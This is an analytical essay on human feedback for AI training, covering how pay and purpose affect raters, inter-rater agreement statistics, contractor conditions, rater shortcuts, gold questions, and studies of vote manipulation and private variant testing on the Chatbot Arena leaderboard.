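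A reward can change the quality of ratings by changing how hard people try or by changing who takes part. The second possibility is the selection problem. Suppose that of 100 people invited, 40 are careful and get 90% of items right, and 60 are casual and get 60% right. If everyone rates one item, 72% of the answers are right. If a longer explanation of the purpose puts off half of the casual people but none of the careful ones, 77% are right, although nobody is trying harder.

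The Zooniverse experiment can't separate these effects, as Lyons and Zhang acknowledge, because people read the message before deciding whether to join. Similar numbers joined each version, but they may have been different sorts of people. In a short survey, volunteers who had read about saving labour reported spending 3 to 6 hours a month on Zooniverse, compared with 7 to 10 hours for those who got the plain invitation, and were less likely to have science-related work experience. So if the message about labour attracted different people, they were not obviously more expert. The survey is only weak evidence, though, because it had just 25 to 32 respondents per version.

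Chandler and Kapelner's design comes closer to isolating effort. Workers received the different descriptions after accepting the job, so the groups started out alike. But everyone then had to watch a three-minute video and pass a quiz without pay, and about a quarter left before completing an image. Workers who were told that their work would be discarded were more likely to leave. Chandler and Kapelner presume that the people who left would have done poor work. If so, the warning reduced accuracy by more than the results show.

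The good cause could have had the reverse effect, by keeping some half-hearted workers who would otherwise have left. Of the people told about the good cause, 80.6% stayed, 4.4 points more than among those given no explanation. If those extra people marked only 30% of cells correctly (an invented figure), the good-cause average without them would have been about 70% instead of 67.6%, and its lead would have been almost 5 points instead of 2.5. A reward could therefore make most people more careful and still leave the average almost unchanged.

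To separate the two effects, a researcher can randomise twice. The researcher first invites a random half of a large group to rate chatbot answers as volunteers and offers the other half $10 to do it. Once people have accepted, the researcher tells a random half of the volunteers that they will get $10 too. Volunteers with and without the fee came for the same reason, so a difference between them shows how the money affects effort. Volunteers with the surprise fee and people who came for the fee are paid the same, so a difference between them shows who each invitation attracted. If volunteers got 85% of items right with or without the fee and the people who came for it got 75%, the fee would be attracting less careful people, not making people less careful.

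The surprise itself might make people grateful and briefly more attentive, so the researcher would need to follow them for more than one session. People must also be unlikely to quit when they hear their terms. A flat fee paid only at the end would give the paid groups a reason to stay, but volunteers could still leave.

Another option is to change the reward for the same person partway through. Ming Yin, Yiling Chen and Yu-An Sun did this with pay that depended on performance. According to Mao and colleagues, they found that the size of the payment alone made no difference to quality, but that raising it during a session improved people's work and lowering it made their work worse. Differences in who joined can't explain that result. But people may have been reacting to feeling treated better or worse than a few minutes earlier, and the effect might not last. A similar experiment could introduce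 a charitable purpose after the first 20 items, although testing the same people again without it would be difficult because they would remember it.

Developers may not always care whether non-monetary rewards make raters more careful or just attract more knowledgeable ones. If an invitation that mentions medical safety attracts nurses who check every dose, the developer gets better ratings even if the message makes no nurse more careful. The difference matters when the developer needs more raters, because interested nurses will run out and the same message may not improve the next recruits' ratings. It also matters for the heteromation account, because attracting knowledgeable people would not show that satisfaction makes a given rater more careful, or that raters neglect the parts they find dull.

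### From pictures to long answers

Some of these results probably carry over to AI feedback. A rater who checks a long answer for false dates is much like a volunteer who looks for dips in a graph. Both search mostly ordinary material for scattered items, and both can stop too soon. Pay per item should encourage raters to stop early here too. A developer could measure the effect with precision (the share of flagged errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors that raters flag).

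The results are less informative about overall preferences, where attentive people can disagree. When Lyons and Zhang measured accuracy, they left out photograph questions that did not seem to have a clear answer. Doing the same with preference comparisons would discard many of the cases that developers most need people to judge.

The effect of motivation also depends on how difficult the task is. Gandhi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Markus Krause and René Kizilcec, in which volunteers and paid workers were about equally good at simple image labelling, but volunteers were better at a complex task of annotating websites. (Only the volunteers labelled images in a game, so the conditions were not identical.) Judging a long answer about tax law or a piece of software is harder still. An interested rater might read to the end but will still miss a mistake they can't recognise. For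 such answers, attracting raters who know the subject may matter more than motivating existing ones.

The time scale also differs. Chandler and Kapelner's workers typically did only a few images, and the longest any of them worked was 2 hours and 35 minutes. The researchers do not expect their results to apply to long-term jobs. A professional rater may read chatbot answers for months, and by then a thank-you video is unlikely to have much effect. Unlike a photograph of a marsh, a chatbot's answer can be pleasant to read, so an enjoyable task might make it harder to judge the answer impartially.

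Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 vary raters' rewards in preference comparisons. In one of the closest, Liu and colleagues had 90 people on Prolific compare AI answers, and varied the gold questions used to check the raters rather than the rewards. Some gold questions looked like ordinary comparisons, while others contained an obvious instruction, such as to select the first option. People who passed the disguised questions were more accurate on the other comparisons than people who failed them, and this gap was wider than for the obvious questions. So a good test can identify careful raters, and a developer could then pay them a bonus, but the study doesn't establish that a bonus or any other reward would have made the rest more careful.

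There is more research on people who make decisions with help from AI, but it doesn't fill the gap. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed how these studies pay participants and found that 47 papers described both a base payment and a bonus, while 41 mentioned only a base payment. Researchers most often set the amount by rule of thumb and did not explain it. Two studies with different pay and different results are hard to compare because nobody knows whether the participants in either one thought the money was worth the effort.

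A useful experiment on AI feedback would recruit all raters with the same invitation, pay them all by the hour, and tell a random half what their ratings were for only after they had signed up. Researchers would plant errors in both lively and dull passages to see where those raters were more careful, if at all. For comparisons without a right answer, researchers would have to show raters the same pair again some days later and see whether they made the same choice.

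## Do rewards explain why ratings are inconsistent?

Two people who compare the same pair of AI answers often choose different ones, and the same person may choose differently a few days later. Some of this inconsistency could come from raters who are careless because they get too little money or satisfaction from the task. Some could also come from raters who want different things from the task and so apply different standards, as the extended heteromation account predicts. Other causes, such as deadlines and vague instructions, have little to do with rewards.

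### How often do raters agree?

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. OpenAI and Anthropic published agreement figures for their early RLHF work, but they measured agreement on different tasks and between different pairs of people. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose the best of four texts, and in its *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they compared two summaries of a post. InstructGPT's raters ranked several answers to a prompt. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn.

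| Project | Pair of people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 (choice of four) | Two researchers | About 60% |
| | Researcher and hired rater | 38% on tone, 46% on summaries |
| OpenAI, 2020 (choice of two) | Two researchers | 73% |
| | Researcher and hired rater | 77% |
| | Two hired raters, in the training data | 72% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two screened raters | 72.6% |
| | Two unscreened raters | 77.3% |
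| Anthropic, 2022 (choice of two) | Researcher and hired rater | About 63% |

In 2020, OpenAI's hired raters agreed with its researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed among themselves, though the margins of error overlap. For InstructGPT, raters OpenAI had not screened agreed with each other more often than the screened raters did.

Later accounts sometimes misreport these figures. Lodoen and Orchard give 76% for OpenAI's annotators and describe Anthropic's 63% as agreement among its annotators, but Anthropic measured agreement between its crowdworkers and its own researchers, on about 320 examples. Anthropic suspected that these examples were unrepresentative because its preference model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

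Recent agreement rates vary even more. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of them.

Much of this range comes from how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, only one of them had called a tie. OpenAI's 2020 figures leave out comparisons where either person was indifferent, so the 2026 raters were not necessarily less consistent than OpenAI's.

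### Why agreement can't measure carelessness

People who choose at random sometimes agree by luck, half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

If raters use all the options equally often, 73% agreement on a choice of two gives a kappa of 0.46, and 60% on a choice of four gives 0.47. OpenAI's researchers were therefore about as consistent in 2019 as in 2020, despite the different raw percentages. Anthropic's 63% gives only 0.26.

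The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Two raters who each pick A on 90% of items, without reading anything, will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and have a kappa of zero. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments, but both gave the same common answer so often that chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, so kappa was slightly negative. Both may have judged well, but their agreement is no evidence that they could spot the exceptions.

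Even a corrected figure doesn't identify the cause of disagreement. Suppose two raters would always agree when attentive, but each answers a two-way choice at random on a share *q* of items. Both are attentive on (1 − *q*)² of the items. They agree on all of those and on half of the rest:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-q)^2 + \frac{1-(1-q)^2}{2} = \frac{1+(1-q)^2}{2}$$

If each person guesses on 20% of items, they agree on 82%, the same figure as for the two people who read nothing. For agreement to fall to 73%, each would have to guess on 32% of items. For it to fall to Anthropic's 63%, the crowdworkers and the company's own researchers would each have to guess on 49%. If the researchers were always attentive, the crowdworkers would have had to guess on 74%. It is hard to believe that the raters were this careless.

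Raters can disagree even when they are all paying full attention. If 84% of people prefer one answer in each pair and 16% prefer the other, two people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time. Carelessness can also raise agreement, since two raters who always pick the longer answer will agree on every pair. A developer therefore needs evidence beyond agreement rates to learn why raters differ.

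### Tired and inattentive raters

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain mistakes as noise, which a developer can reduce by fixing the errors or the method. It treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences as signal worth recording. The causes can combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways, so unclear wording can look like a difference in values.

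Asking the same person twice rules out differences between people. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times out of 75, or 68%. When they had first called one answer much better, they repeated the choice 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this gap could be due to chance, though it makes sense that people would be less consistent when two answers seem close in quality.

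Careful raters can also be inconsistent. Someone who finds two answers almost equally good has no strong reason to choose the same one each time. People also change their minds, or care more about brevity on a busy day. About a third of choices changed even though the raters were judging answers to their own questions, which presumably interested them more than most.

The same researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments, about 16%, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. That share is only a rough guide to inattention, because an incomplete pair may not be the rater's fault and some inattentive raters will have passed the checks.

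In 2020, OpenAI tried leaving out the workers who agreed least with others, but this did not improve its reward model. This suggests that careless individuals were not OpenAI's main problem, because removing them should have helped if a few had caused most of the disagreement. But OpenAI had already been dismissing its worst performers, and leaving more people out also meant training on less data, so some careless raters may have remained.

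There is much less evidence about fatigue. OpenAI worried that raters' standards might drift over the months, so it included a familiar kind of comparison in most batches and found that the raters' preferences stayed fairly constant. That check could detect a gradual change across the group, but it could not show whether an individual rater got tired every afternoon.

### Three minutes for an answer

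Google's contract raters have complained more about time than about boredom. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes the thousands of people who checked answers for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They worked for firms such as Appen and Accenture, and some earned as little as $14 an hour. Internal documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing answers. Six workers said their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown over the previous year. They judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise in them.

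Three minutes is enough to rate some answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of answers about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. They are 356 and 53 words long, so someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 1 minute 40 seconds to read both. The remaining 1 minute 20 seconds might be enough to judge a matter of taste, but it would not be enough to check a dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that appears in an example in Google's instructions, unless the rater already knew the right dose or found it quickly.

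Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker, warned Congress in a letter that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He also said that an automatic system flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews.

Two years later, raters at another contractor, GlobalLogic, were working on Gemini, Bard's successor. In April 2025 they published a letter demanding better pay parity and job security, according to The Nation (2025). One person who works with these raters estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Raters' expertise had also come into question again, in a report that they had to judge answers outside their fields. In a response carried by Android Authority, Google said that raters give feedback on style and format as well as reviewing content, and that it uses their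 ratings in aggregate to measure how well its systems work.

Google's response is reasonable for ratings of tone, since a rater doesn't need to be a pharmacist to judge whether an explanation of a drug is clear. But it doesn't help a rater who is asked whether the explanation is accurate.

These accounts make it likely that deadlines and unfamiliar subjects reduce accuracy, but they contain no measurements of agreement between raters. Raters who run out of time might guess and so disagree more, or they might all trust the more confident answer and so agree more while being wrong. Making the task more enjoyable would not give them more time or teach them an unfamiliar subject such as pharmacology.

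### What the instructions leave open

Google's instructions said that answers should not contain inaccurate or misleading information, but also told raters judging helpfulness, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One example answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, an error the instructions called minor in context. Raters who follow these instructions conscientiously may still have to decide alone which errors are minor, and they could easily disagree.

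InstructGPT's raters had a similar difficulty. OpenAI asked them to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but an answer can be one of these without the others. It put helpfulness first during training, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Coyne thinks instructions like these leave raters unsure whether to apply company policy, their own values or the community's, and that this may partly explain low agreement. This is plausible, but testing it would require giving similar raters different instructions.

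The closest thing to a test comes from OpenAI. Its researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. A shared understanding of the task could therefore remove much of the disagreement. But some of the improvement may have come from one person pointing out an error the other had missed, or giving in to a more persuasive colleague, rather than from clearer standards.

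Anthropic deliberately left more to its raters' intuition than OpenAI did, and its raters and researchers agreed less often. Vaguer guidance may be one reason. But Anthropic's raters also judged open-ended conversations instead of summaries, and OpenAI kept only raters whose agreement with its researchers met a minimum, so the difference in agreement has several causes.

### Differences in taste and values

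Many disagreements seem to be about style. Zhang and colleagues searched MultiPref and another public dataset, HelpSteer2, for comparisons on which raters had preferred different answers, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. The disagreements that remained made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then examined samples by hand and assigned each disagreement one or more causes.

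| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the AI's answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

They concluded that most disagreements came from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes. This is probably right, but their method can't fully establish it, because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. If one answer is much longer than the other, two raters may disagree because they have different considered views about length, or because only one of them read both answers to the end.

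Choosing raters with more expertise doesn't remove the disagreement. Jha took the 2,885 MultiPref items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these, the experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners. Much of this could be luck rather than a difference in standards. If all four raters independently picked the better of two answers 84% of the time, the two pairs would pick opposite winners on about 7% of such items.

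Raters differ in their values as well as their taste. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, some about their values or a controversial subject, and received up to four answers. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what made an answer good, and all earned £9 an hour.

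The participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, but they disagreed widely about whether a model should reflect their own values. Where people lived also affected which models they preferred. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, while a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because rankings based on 100 people were noisy. No model suited a majority in the representative American sample, where the most popular one had a 45% chance of beating three others chosen at random.

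PRISM can't provide an agreement rate, as Jha notes, because no two people rated the same conversation. Someone who asks about abortion and someone who asks about recipes may prefer different models only because the models have different strengths. Kirk and colleagues partly dealt with this by looking for nearly identical prompts from different people, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked. They found that people's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

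Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave people the same prompts from the start. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers to each, including some that the researchers had selected to express contrasting values. For example, a person struggling with a loss might want an answer that draws on their faith or one that doesn't mention religion. In every country, the average preference was close to the middle between traditional and secular answers, but many people leaned clearly towards one or the other.

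Random clicking would tend to leave a person near the middle, so inattention poorly explains why some people lean strongly one way. But each person's position was based on only about 14 prompts across two scales, so some of the spread will be due to chance. The study is still the strongest evidence that large groups of people want different answers to the same question, and that raters would disagree however well a developer treated them.

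### When is disagreement an error?

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about blood pressure medicine with a dose and some reassurance. One rater marks it down for being too chatty, and another likes it. Coyne's three roles for raters lead to different views of this disagreement.

If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgment, at least one of the two raters has made a mistake, because the designers either want the reassurance or don't. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, describing its raters as aligning the model "to our preferences". In selecting raters, it favoured those who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. By that standard, agreement between raters is also a sensible measure of quality.

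If raters provide evidence, the meaning of their disagreement depends on what the evidence is about. Two opposite verdicts on whether a dose is correct can't both be right, and agreement is a useful though imperfect sign of accuracy. When raters report whether people like to be reassured, a 60–40 split shows how preferences vary, and a majority vote would discard that information.

If raters have authority of their own, their disagreement is more like a divided vote than inconsistency. Coyne therefore advises against using agreement rates or gold answers to check raters who hold authority or represent the public's preferences. It matters more whether the raters are representative and whether the rule for combining their votes is fair.

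Anthropic called its 63% figure poor, but it had let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and Coyne classes these workers as sources of evidence. A worker who liked a friendlier reply than a researcher did was therefore not clearly wrong. However, the same workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, which is a factual defect whoever is judging. Coyne recommends separating questions of fact from questions of preference, so that a developer could check the link or the dose against a right answer and treat chattiness as a preference.

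Reward models often don't capture this distinction. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained in the usual way favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed. A developer who treats every disagreement as noise can therefore end up with a model that strongly favours one answer on questions that divide the public.

### How much could rewards explain?

OpenAI's 2020 figures allow a rough estimate of the share of disagreement that comes from careless raters. Its researchers had designed the task and presumably cared about the result, so their 73% agreement is a reasonable guide to how often attentive people agree. If *a* is the agreement between attentive raters and *A* is the agreement between hired raters, and careless answers are random, then

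$$(1-q)^2 = \frac{A - 0.5}{a - 0.5}$$

The hired raters agreed 72% of the time, which implies that they answered about 2% of items at random. But the researchers' figure has a margin of error of 4 points, so the true agreement rate for attentive people could be 77%. In that case, the hired raters answered about 10% of items at random. Carelessness would then account for 5 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement, compared with 1 point on the lower estimate.

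This estimate is rough because the researchers and the hired raters did not judge exactly the same comparisons, and the researchers may have been careless at times too. It also misses carelessness when raters share a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. Not all carelessness has to do with rewards, since a rater who enjoys the work and is paid well can still be tired.

The estimate applies to raters whom OpenAI trained, monitored and paid by the hour. The share is probably larger where supervision is weaker. Nobody has a good figure for visitors who vote on public sites. Better rewards might make ratings there noticeably more consistent, although the experiments on volunteers and paid workers suggest that how people are paid can matter as much as any feeling of purpose.

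Rewards could also affect consistency by attracting people with different standards. PRISM's participants all received the same hourly pay and still preferred different models, so raters can disagree widely even when their rewards don't differ. But Kirk and colleagues compared their rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, where the raters are unpaid visitors, and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM and some open models did significantly better. Kirk and colleagues list "task incentives" as one possible reason, along with PRISM's more diverse participants and more controversial topics.

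That is the closest thing to evidence for the prediction that raters with different motives apply different standards. It is weak evidence because someone who visits a site for help with code differs from a paid participant discussing religion in many ways besides motive.

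## When do raters or outsiders manipulate ratings?

People can cheat at rating in two ways. A rater shortcut is collecting the benefit of a task without making the judgment, as when a paid rater clicks at random to finish sooner. Vote manipulation is casting or arranging ratings to change a model's score or rank. Unlike manipulators, raters who take shortcuts usually don't care which model wins.

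The extended heteromation account predicts that unpaid raters have little reason to game ratings for money, since they earn nothing by rushing. Even if that is true, other people may have a reason to interfere. For example, a developer may want its model to look better, or a stranger may have bet on the result.

### Shortcuts in paid work

A rater paid per task earns more per hour by spending less time on each one, and chatbots have made this easier for written work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated an earlier summarising task on Mechanical Turk. They used workers' keystrokes and a detector of machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

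That figure is now old, and it comes from a task that suits chatbots unusually well, because writing a summary takes minutes and pasting the text into a chatbot saves most of that time. Veselovsky and colleagues did not know whether the result would carry over to other tasks. A preference comparison needs only a click, and a lazy rater can guess faster than a chatbot can answer. Raters are probably more tempted to use a chatbot when a developer also asks them to write reasons or a model answer.

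AI developers' own projects have had this problem too. In 2025, Futurism described internal documents from the data company Scale AI that the magazine *Inc.* had obtained. They cover "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's AI, which Scale AI was supposed to staff with specialists. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". In many cases, the spammers still got paid.

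Gibberish is easy to spot, so Scale AI's checks must also have been weak. Many workers had accused the company of wage theft. People who expect unfair treatment may feel less obliged to work honestly, but that is a guess about these workers' motives.

A rater who secretly asks a chatbot which answer is better may do less damage than one who guesses, because a good chatbot will detect many factual errors. But the developer is paying to learn what people think. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their ratings will also reflect its preferences, so their errors will lean the same way instead of being random.

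### How gold questions catch guessing

One defence is to include gold questions, whose answers the developer already knows, and drop raters who get too many wrong. A rater who guesses between two options has a 1 in 2 chance of being right each time, so the chance of getting five gold questions right is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

A strict test also removes many good raters. If a careful rater gets 90% of gold questions right, their chance of getting five out of five is only 59%. Among 900 careful raters and 100 guessers, this test would pass about three guessers and reject about 369 careful raters. The developer can lower the pass mark, but more guessers will also pass unless the test is longer.

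The table shows each kind of rater's chance of passing. The rater in the middle column answers half of the questions carefully and guesses on the rest, and so gets 70% right overall.

| Pass mark | Always guesses | Careful half the time | Always careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 3% | 17% | 59% |
| 4 out of 5 | 19% | 53% | 92% |
| 8 out of 10 | 5% | 38% | 93% |
| 15 out of 20 | 2% | 42% | 99% |

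Twenty questions separate careful raters from guessers very well, but 42% of raters who pay attention only half the time still pass. These raters may be more common than guessers, since most people who get tired or bored don't stop reading altogether.

Gold questions cost money in two ways. Someone has to establish the right answers, which may take an expert for a medical or legal question. The developer also pays raters to answer questions it already has answers to. If one task in ten is a gold question, it pays for ten judgments to get nine new ones. It also has to keep adding new gold questions, because raters who stay for months may start to recognise the old ones or tell each other the answers.

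The method works poorly on matters of taste, and it can miss a rater who always picks the longer answer. A rater who consults a chatbot will probably pass too, because chatbots are most likely to be right on questions with a definite answer.

### Paying raters to agree

A developer can check raters without knowing any right answers by giving two of them the same pair of outputs and paying a bonus if their answers match. An experiment on Mechanical Turk by Aaron Shaw and his colleagues gives this idea some support, since the two schemes that improved work both tied pay to other people's answers.

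Whether the bonus makes careful work worthwhile depends on its size. Let *a* be the share of pairs on which two attentive raters match, *b* the bonus, and *c* what it costs a rater in time to judge one pair carefully. A rater who guesses on a two-way choice matches an attentive partner half the time, so careful work pays only if

$$b\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) > c$$

If attentive raters match on 73% of pairs, reading carefully raises the chance of the bonus by 23 percentage points over guessing. A 10-cent bonus makes careful reading worth 2.3 cents, which at $15 an hour pays for less than six seconds. To cover three minutes of reading, the bonus would have to exceed $3.

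Raters can also match without reading the answers. If both always pick the longer one, they match every time and earn more than two careful raters do. They don't have to conspire, because each only has to expect the other to pick the longer answer too.

The developer can partly fix this by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. It pays when two raters' choices match on the same pair of answers, and deducts money when one rater's choice on that pair matches the other's choice on a different pair. Two raters who always click the left-hand answer then earn nothing, because they match just as often on different pairs.

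But this doesn't catch raters who both always choose the longer answer. The longer answer may be on the left or the right, so they match on every shared pair but on only about half of the different ones. Their average score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while two careful raters who match on 73% of shared pairs score about 0.23.

The bonus can also discourage honesty when tastes differ. If 70% of people like a chatty answer, a rater who dislikes it has a 30% chance of matching a random partner by answering honestly, but a 70% chance by giving the majority's view. A developer that wants to know how opinion divides would then get misleading ratings. It would also have to buy at least two ratings of every pair, though this matters little if it wanted several opinions anyway.

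### How a visitor's vote becomes a rank

Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models, doesn't pay for votes. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site attracted visitors by giving them free access to more than 50 models, including commercial ones such as GPT-4. It let visitors ask whatever they wanted, partly to encourage them to use it. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes, or fewer than three each on average.

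The site treats each vote as the result of a match and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to find the scores, one per model, that best fit all the results. A win against a strong model therefore counts for more than a win against a weak one, and the site can compare two models that have never been paired. It also weights the votes to correct for showing some pairings more often than others.

The scores use a scale like the one for chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 of every 100 votes that aren't ties, and one with a 10-point lead about 51. Because small leads can be luck, Chiang and colleagues gave each score a margin of error. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose margins lay entirely above its own, so several models could share a rank.

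To check the quality of the original votes, Berkeley graduate students acting as experts judged 160 randomly drawn comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, without knowing which model had written each answer. They did the same for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They checked facts with a search engine and usually took three to five minutes on each comparison.

| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
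|---|---|---|
| Visitors agreed with each expert | 73% and 78% | 74% and 83% |
| The two experts agreed with each other | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate with visitors | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate with each expert | 89% and 87% | 83% and 89% |

Chiang and colleagues considered this good agreement, and attributed most of the visitors' shortfall to mistakes such as overlooking factual errors. Visitors picked the stronger model overall, but less often than the experts. For random voting to explain the whole difference, about 18% of votes in the first set and 27% in the second would have to be random. These rough figures are probably too high, because an attentive visitor can still miss an error that takes a search engine to find. Some visitors may also have been right to disagree with the experts, since they had asked the question and knew what they wanted.

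The test was also fairly easy because GPT-4 Turbo was clearly better than both opponents, while many models on the leaderboard have similar scores.

The checks that developers use on paid raters don't suit a site like this. Visitors write their own prompts, so the site can't add gold questions, which have known answers, without interrupting them. Answering five of these would also be more work than the average visitor did in total. The site can't reward raters for agreeing with each other either, because only one person sees each pair of answers.

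### From research project to company

The site later became a company, LMArena, which changed its name to Arena in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. By June 2026 it had more than 10 million visitors a month and had collected 82 million votes from 700 million conversations. Users therefore didn't vote in most conversations, although some took place in a mode where users aren't asked to.

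Arena makes its money by selling evaluations. Its *FAQ* lists its customers as businesses, developers and "model labs", the companies whose models appear on the leaderboard. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that revenue from this service had reached an annual rate of $100 million. In January, the rate had been $30 million and investors had valued the company at $1.7 billion. In October, they invested another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

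This fits Ekbia and Nardi's 2017 definition of heteromation, because the company built its business on free labour. The company's value depends on people believing the rankings, yet customers who pay for its evaluations also compete for places on its leaderboard.

That conflict of interest isn't evidence that customers get better ranks. Arena has published part of its data and the software that calculates its rankings, so outsiders can check some of its work. But a high rank became more valuable to developers as Arena grew from a research project into a billion-dollar company.

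### Careless and hostile votes

Most studies of the site's weaknesses are simulations, because distorting the real rankings would harm everyone who relies on them. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, a model could move several places if 10% of the votes were random or hostile.

Smaller numbers of hostile votes had less reliable effects. When only 1% of votes were cast to favour the chosen model, two of the three models Zhao and colleagues followed rose two or three places, but the other fell by two. Chance evidently matters as much as the manipulation at that level. They justified their figure of 10% hostile votes by noting that the site shows new models more often, which gives an attacker more chances to vote for one. A real attacker would still have to get that many votes past the site's checks.

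In October 2024, they also tested those checks on the live site by submitting 100 automated prompts. The site accepted votes from the program despite using two commercial systems to block bots. They voted only for ties to avoid distorting the results. The test showed that a program could vote, but it was too small and harmless to show whether the site would have noticed a larger campaign.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that, in an offline copy of Chatbot Arena, about a thousand votes were enough to promote one model or demote its rivals. The real site received one to two thousand votes a day in early 2024, so this was about a day's voting or less. Blind voting gave only limited protection, because people may still be able to tell which model wrote an answer when its name is hidden.

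The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences. The site already blocked bots, limited how quickly anyone could vote and looked for malicious users. According to the researchers' analysis, the new measures made an attack substantially more expensive. An attack is still possible, and whether it is worth the cost depends on what the attacker stands to gain.

One of the older defences compares a visitor's votes with other people's votes on the same pairs of models. If most people prefer model X to model Y and one visitor keeps choosing Y, each vote adds a little to the evidence that something is wrong. Chiang and colleagues tested this on 25 visitors whose behaviour was clearly odd, such as typing "hi" a hundred times, and 25 who seemed normal. At the stricter of two settings, the test caught 13 of the 25 odd visitors and wrongly flagged one normal one.

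A looser setting would catch more cheats but also flag more honest people with unusual tastes. Someone who really prefers an unpopular model can look just like a fan who votes for it out of loyalty. Filtering out these honest voters makes the votes look more consistent, but the leaderboard then underrepresents a minority whose preferences it is supposed to count.

Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each visitor's overall ranking of the models, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. But most visitors probably vote too few times for this to work. Asking for a written reason might also make apathetic people think harder or give up, but it would put off some careful visitors too, and anyone who didn't want to write a reason could have a chatbot do it.

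### Testing many versions in private

Developers can also improve a model's position without casting false votes. They test several versions on the site under codenames, see how visitors rate them, and release only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of 2 million comparisons and 243 models. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from university labs.

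Part of the advantage is luck. Every measured score is partly random, because it depends on which people happened to vote and what they asked. If a developer tests *N* equally good versions and keeps the highest score, the expected result is

$$E[\text{best score}] = \mu + k_N\,\sigma$$

where μ is the versions' true score, σ is the typical random error in one score, and *k*_N grows slowly with the number of tests. For normally distributed errors, it is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

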